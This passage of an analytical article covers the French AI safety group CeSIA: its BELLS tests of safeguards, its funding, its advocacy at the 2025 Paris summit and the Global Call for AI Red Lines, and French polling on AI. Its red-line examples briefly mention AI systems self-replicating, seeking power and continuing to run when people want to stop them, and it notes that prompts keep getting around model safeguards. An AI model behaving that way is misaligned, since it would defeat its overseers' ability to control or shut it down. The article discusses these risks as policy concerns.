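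*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, partly reversed the finding. It tested 33 systems and also compared their speed and cost. The best specialised filters now matched the best general models at recognising harmful content, and specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. General models still did better on most tests of disguised requests, but two specialised detectors were best at spotting malicious instructions hidden in other material.

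In 2024 CeSIA's message was that safeguards "are not ready yet". Two years later it published a more favourable result, which is some reassurance that the search for "narratives" has not distorted the research. Only one of the three authors worked at CeSIA, and the other two took part through SPAR, an outside research programme. This supports Berthet's claim that a few people could keep the project going.

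### AI ethics and the search for policy staff

The founders also feared making the French debate more hostile. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and some regard talk of future catastrophe as a distraction from these harms. People in AI safety tend to reply that the worst harms are still to come. The founders wrote in their application that the two fields were "somewhat divided" and that they saw "sparks" of this division in France.

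The division mattered more to CeSIA than to its critics, because CeSIA could have lost access to both universities and the government in an open quarrel. Dana and colleagues had noted in 2023 that AI ethics was better established in French universities, so professors could teach it and find support for their research more easily. Anne Bouverot, the lead organiser of the Paris summit, was mainly concerned about bias, discrimination and concentrated power, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*.

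CeSIA responded by inviting people with different views to the same panels and round tables. Participants included the French data protection authority, the national cybersecurity agency, Mistral and Mozilla. This is a sensible way to meet institutions, but the participants CeSIA named were mostly public bodies and companies, and it is unclear whether relations with ethics researchers improved. Joint research, which Dana and colleagues had wanted, would be better evidence of improvement than shared panels.

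CeSIA filled the policy post that had worried the founders. The OECD's profile *Charles Martinet* lists Martinet as head of policy, with earlier experience at the French economy ministry and the European Parliament. Martinet is also a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so may not work for CeSIA full time. In 2026 CeSIA was looking for another senior policy person, this time without requiring French. This greatly widens the pool of candidates but may make it harder for the person hired to deal with French officials.

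### Funding, leadership and the 18-month aim

CeSIA's early money came mainly from private philanthropy. Its announcement lists Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation, but not the amounts they gave. Several of these funders specialise in AI safety or existential risk, so they are likely to understand the work, but their support also makes it easy for critics to portray CeSIA as the voice of a foreign movement. One of CeSIA's advisers, Fabien Roger, worked at Anthropic, whose models were among those BELLS tested. Nothing suggests that this affected the results.

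Ségerie was still executive director in 2026. Variengien had stepped back early, and the announcement already listed him among outside collaborators, although the OECD's profile *Alexandre Variengien* still lists him as head of research. CeSIA's May 2026 recruitment notice includes a post for an operations and executive associate to support the leadership, but it is unclear from the notice whether Berthet still heads operations.

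In that notice, CeSIA's *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* (2026), the organisation set itself a goal for the next 18 months, which run to about November 2027. It wants to build "the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones". This has four parts:

- technical definitions of how much risk is too much
- evaluations that do not depend on AI companies' goodwill
- laws that oblige companies to disclose information
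- international coordination, so that a cautious company does not lose out to its rivals

CeSIA thinks the AI industry, which largely sets and checks its own safety limits, has the same faults as banking before the 2008 crash. Banks used their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed, and credit rating agencies were paid by the firms whose products they rated. The comparison is useful, but it also shows how hard such faults are to correct. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers about the dangers in 2005, and by CeSIA's own account nobody corrected the faults before the crash.

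"Institutional capacity" is also vague enough that CeSIA could claim success without any new law. Disclosure is the easiest part to check, since it depends on whether a parliament passes a law requiring it. In the EU, the AI Act already places binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so much of the work there will be enforcement. International coordination depends on governments, which CeSIA's team of seven can only advise.

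## Advocacy at the 2025 Paris summit and for AI red lines

CeSIA had its first large opportunity to influence governments within a year of its founding, when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments had held similar meetings at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. CeSIA wanted governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that every country would prohibit.

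### French policy before the summit

France dropped the name "AI Safety Summit", which Britain had used for its meeting, and divided the programme into five themes: AI for good, the business ecosystem, security and safety, global governance, and work. *Introduction to French AI Policy* expressed the view that none of the organisers expected AI to pose a catastrophic risk in the coming years, and the fear that safety would lose much of its place at the summit. This was one insider's reading of what officials believed, but the choice of themes is consistent with it.

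CeSIA also disagreed with the government's advisers about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, alter and run. In March 2024, the committee on generative AI had argued that releasing more of these models added no danger, because models that could spread disinformation were already public and current models did not make biological weapons easier to build. CeSIA worried that many more people could misuse future models, and that those models might one day copy themselves. The committee's argument may have been sound for the models of early 2024, but it has to be checked again for each stronger model before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

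France had expressed significant reservations about the EU AI Act during negotiations. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral, had worked to loosen the Act's rules on general-purpose systems. The committee mainly feared that France would fall behind the United States and become irrelevant.

But the committee also wanted France to lead international AI governance and called for a world organisation for AI. This gave CeSIA an opening, because officials who thought the worst risks were exaggerated might still want credit for an international agreement.

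### CeSIA's campaign

CeSIA published an op-ed, supported by Yoshua Bengio, arguing that it was urgent to define "red lines that must not be crossed". Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His support was useful in France, where LeCun was the best-known sceptic of AI risk, because it showed that leading scientists disagreed.

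To reach the public, CeSIA advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers. One of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month, which CeSIA equated to almost 10% of French YouTube users. That estimate counts each view as a different person in France, but some people watch twice and others watch from Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec. Half as many viewers would still be a large audience for a team of eight employees, but it is unclear what viewers remembered or did afterwards.

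The team reached institutions through round tables and presentations at their headquarters. Staff generally presented failures that researchers had already demonstrated, rather than theoretical arguments such as the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This is sensible when officials have only an hour, but the dangers that most worry CeSIA, such as losing control of an AI system, are the hardest to demonstrate before they happen.

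CeSIA also answered the summit's expert consultation, and the final report to the organisers cited its response 11 times. It then co-organised a symposium in autumn 2024 with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dan Nechita, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament. CeSIA reported that everyone on the panel was interested in red lines. Bengio and Russell already supported the idea, so the panel's agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion.

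In January and February 2025, CeSIA continued its round tables as an official side event of the summit. Ségerie's 2026 CV also lists an official side event with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the evaluation organisation METR and the United Nations. This event may have been part of the same series.

### What the summit produced

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It listed safety alongside aims such as wider access, good jobs and lower energy use, but set no red lines. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

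For the French government, the summit was mainly about investment and growth. "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate," Emmanuel Macron said there. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the meeting a missed opportunity. CeSIA wrote in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* (2026) that the summit had brought no significant progress on coordinating responses to AI risks.

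CeSIA had therefore gained access without changing the outcome. Its response was cited eleven times, which shows that someone read it and found it useful, but not that the organisers adopted any of its recommendations. CeSIA also worked on the planned French evaluation centre. The government announced that centre in May 2024, when CeSIA was at most a few months old, so CeSIA may have helped to shape it but is unlikely to be the reason it was planned.

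French policy did not become stricter soon after the summit either. When the European Commission proposed lighter rules, CeSIA objected in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that AI providers would be judging their own case. France backed the resulting package, the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by nearly two years.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

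After the summit, the campaign for red lines became international. On 22 September 2025, during the annual session of the United Nations General Assembly, CeSIA and The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Ségerie and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society were the lead organisers, and Ségerie's CV lists him as the initiator. CeSIA does not credit Berthet with any particular task in its accounts of the summit work and the call.

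The idea came from the earlier work in Paris. The op-ed had made the same demand, and the symposium panel had discussed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, reports that thousands of citizens and experts consulted before the summit had made enforceable red lines a priority. Although the summit was disappointing, the preparation for it gave CeSIA a slogan, evidence of support and contacts for its next campaign.

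The organisers urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Their own timetable is more modest. By the same date, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch talks on a treaty. Governments could therefore follow the timetable and still not reach an agreement by the call's deadline.

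The campaign does not endorse any specific red line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It offers examples of two kinds. Some concern what people may do with AI:

- letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human

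Others concern what an AI system itself may do, whatever its user wants:

- helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction
- copying or greatly improving itself without explicit human authorisation
- continuing to run when people have lost control and want to stop it

A ban on a use of AI applies to the people and organisations that deploy it, while a ban on a behaviour applies to the developer, who must build a system that will not behave that way even when a user tries to make it do so.

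More than 200 people signed at the launch. The essay on the OECD's site reported over 50 organisations, and The Verge reported over 70. By mid-2026 the campaign had more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. The signatories included 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and two research institutes in Beijing also signed.

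This is an impressive list for a campaign that a small Paris organisation helped to start, and its Chinese signatories make the campaign harder to dismiss as a Western project. But the heads of state and ministers had all left office, so their signatures committed no government. The number of organisations is also less informative than the names, since it includes ML4Good, which CeSIA's own team had created, and Effective Altruism Sweden.

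### Can red lines work?

Critics can object that the red lines are too vague to enforce. The essay on the OECD's site gives "power-seeking" as a hard case, because an AI system that asks for more computing power may be trying to escape control or just trying to finish its task. The essay proposes defining clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The line is easier to draw for self-replication, where a tester can look for an identifiable action.

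Much would depend on how the red lines were worded. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of systems that find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview recently found 271 such vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, in work with its maker, Mozilla, and Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. The rule would presumably allow Mozilla limited access, but someone would still have to decide how many partners a company could admit before it no longer had real control over access.

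Proving that a system will not cross a red line is harder than wording the line. The essay would require developers to prove this in advance, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must demonstrate that an accident is extremely unlikely. It says of the makers of today's language models that "probably they cannot". Nobody understands the models well enough, and people keep finding prompts that get around their safeguards, as CeSIA's own BELLS tests showed. The essay argues that such developers should go back and design safer systems, because the acceptable level of danger should not depend on what companies find convenient.

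That reply is consistent, but it makes the proposal far more radical than it first appears. The campaign presents red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. If developers had to prove compliance to a nuclear standard, a rule against helping with biological weapons could take most current language models off the market. Few governments would accept that. A weaker standard, such as passing demanding tests by independent experts, would be easier to agree on but would leave some of the risk. The organisers will probably have to choose between the two standards, which they have not done in the call.

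For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear material, since people can copy a trained model in hours and hide it on ordinary computers. Training the largest models still takes big data centres, which are easier to find, so inspecting training looks more feasible than inspecting use.

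The great powers may refuse to accept red lines. At the 2026 summit in Delhi, the American official Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Later that year, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the United States and China as moving further apart. The organisers reply that rivals signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that middle powers banned landmines without the largest military states.

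These precedents vary in strength. A country that gives up landmines protects its own civilians whatever others do, but a ban on dangerous AI that left out the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model, because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Middle powers can also refuse to let companies sell non-compliant AI systems in their markets, an advantage they lacked with landmines.

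The United States and China also have some common ground. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI. But the nuclear agreement requires neither side to give up much, since neither wants to hand that control to AI. Limits on the most capable commercial models would require them to give up much more. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

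### What governments had done by December 2026

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended, but their declaration described each of its measures as voluntary and not legally binding. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (2026) counts 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration. CeSIA also co-organised a workshop in Delhi on defining unacceptable risks, with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO.

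This was one of six workshops the campaign held in five countries in six months. Another was at a conference at UNESCO in Paris, and a UNESCO network has since set up a group to work on red lines. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are likely to favour them, and agreeing on a list of dangers is much easier than agreeing where to draw each line. The workshops are still useful preparation, because diplomats need draft definitions before they can negotiate.

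In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting that produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

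The declaration's signatories promise common methods for evaluating advanced models, publication of non-sensitive results and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. This is close to the campaign's red line on systems that nobody can stop, but the declaration does not ban systems that lack such mechanisms, and it contains no list of prohibitions. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives reluctant companies wide discretion.

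Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The criticism is fair by the standard of the red lines campaign, though the declaration deals with loss of control far more directly than the 2025 summit statement did.

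Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline would fall in late 2027. By early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's own deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it demanded.

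France had nevertheless changed its position since 2024. It made an international consensus on AI safety a priority of its 2026 presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. In October Inria, the national computer science institute, launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, as LaLIST reported in *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). CeSIA had argued for moves in this direction, but so had many others, and by 2026 AI models had become more alarming. CeSIA pointed to Mythos as a reason why even the Trump administration might change course. The best argument for CeSIA's influence is that it had people and proposals ready when officials became interested, but how much this mattered is very hard to measure from outside.

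### The OpinionWay poll

Before a meeting of G7 ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026, CeSIA published a poll it had commissioned from the French company OpinionWay. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate the development of AI in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it. Respondents preferred AI to prioritise "safety, rights and ethics" over "performance and innovation" by 62% to 21%. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights.

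CeSIA did not give the sample size, interview dates or full questions in its newsletter, so readers cannot work out the margin of error or check for leading wording. Its claim that accelerated development unites everyone against it goes too far, since 8% want to speed up, 42% want to slow down sharply or stop, and the other half chose neither. Few people would oppose a ban on AI that threatens human life before learning which products it would affect.

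Other polls suggest that the worry is real. In a September survey by Public First for Politico, 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to Loupia in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026). Levy reports in *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* (2026) that 48.3% would suspend development of the most advanced models, compared with 42% in CeSIA's poll.

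People are more divided when a question mentions slowing innovation. In a poll of 1,503 adults that the polling company Elabe conducted for the Hauts-de-France region on 1 and 2 June 2026, 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, and 43% preferred rules balanced with innovation (Xinhua, *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA*, 2026). CeSIA wrote that France had a "democratic mandate" to act. The polls suggest that a French government could regulate AI without much public resistance. They are weaker evidence that voters would punish a government that did not, because people can worry about AI and still vote on pensions, prices or immigration.
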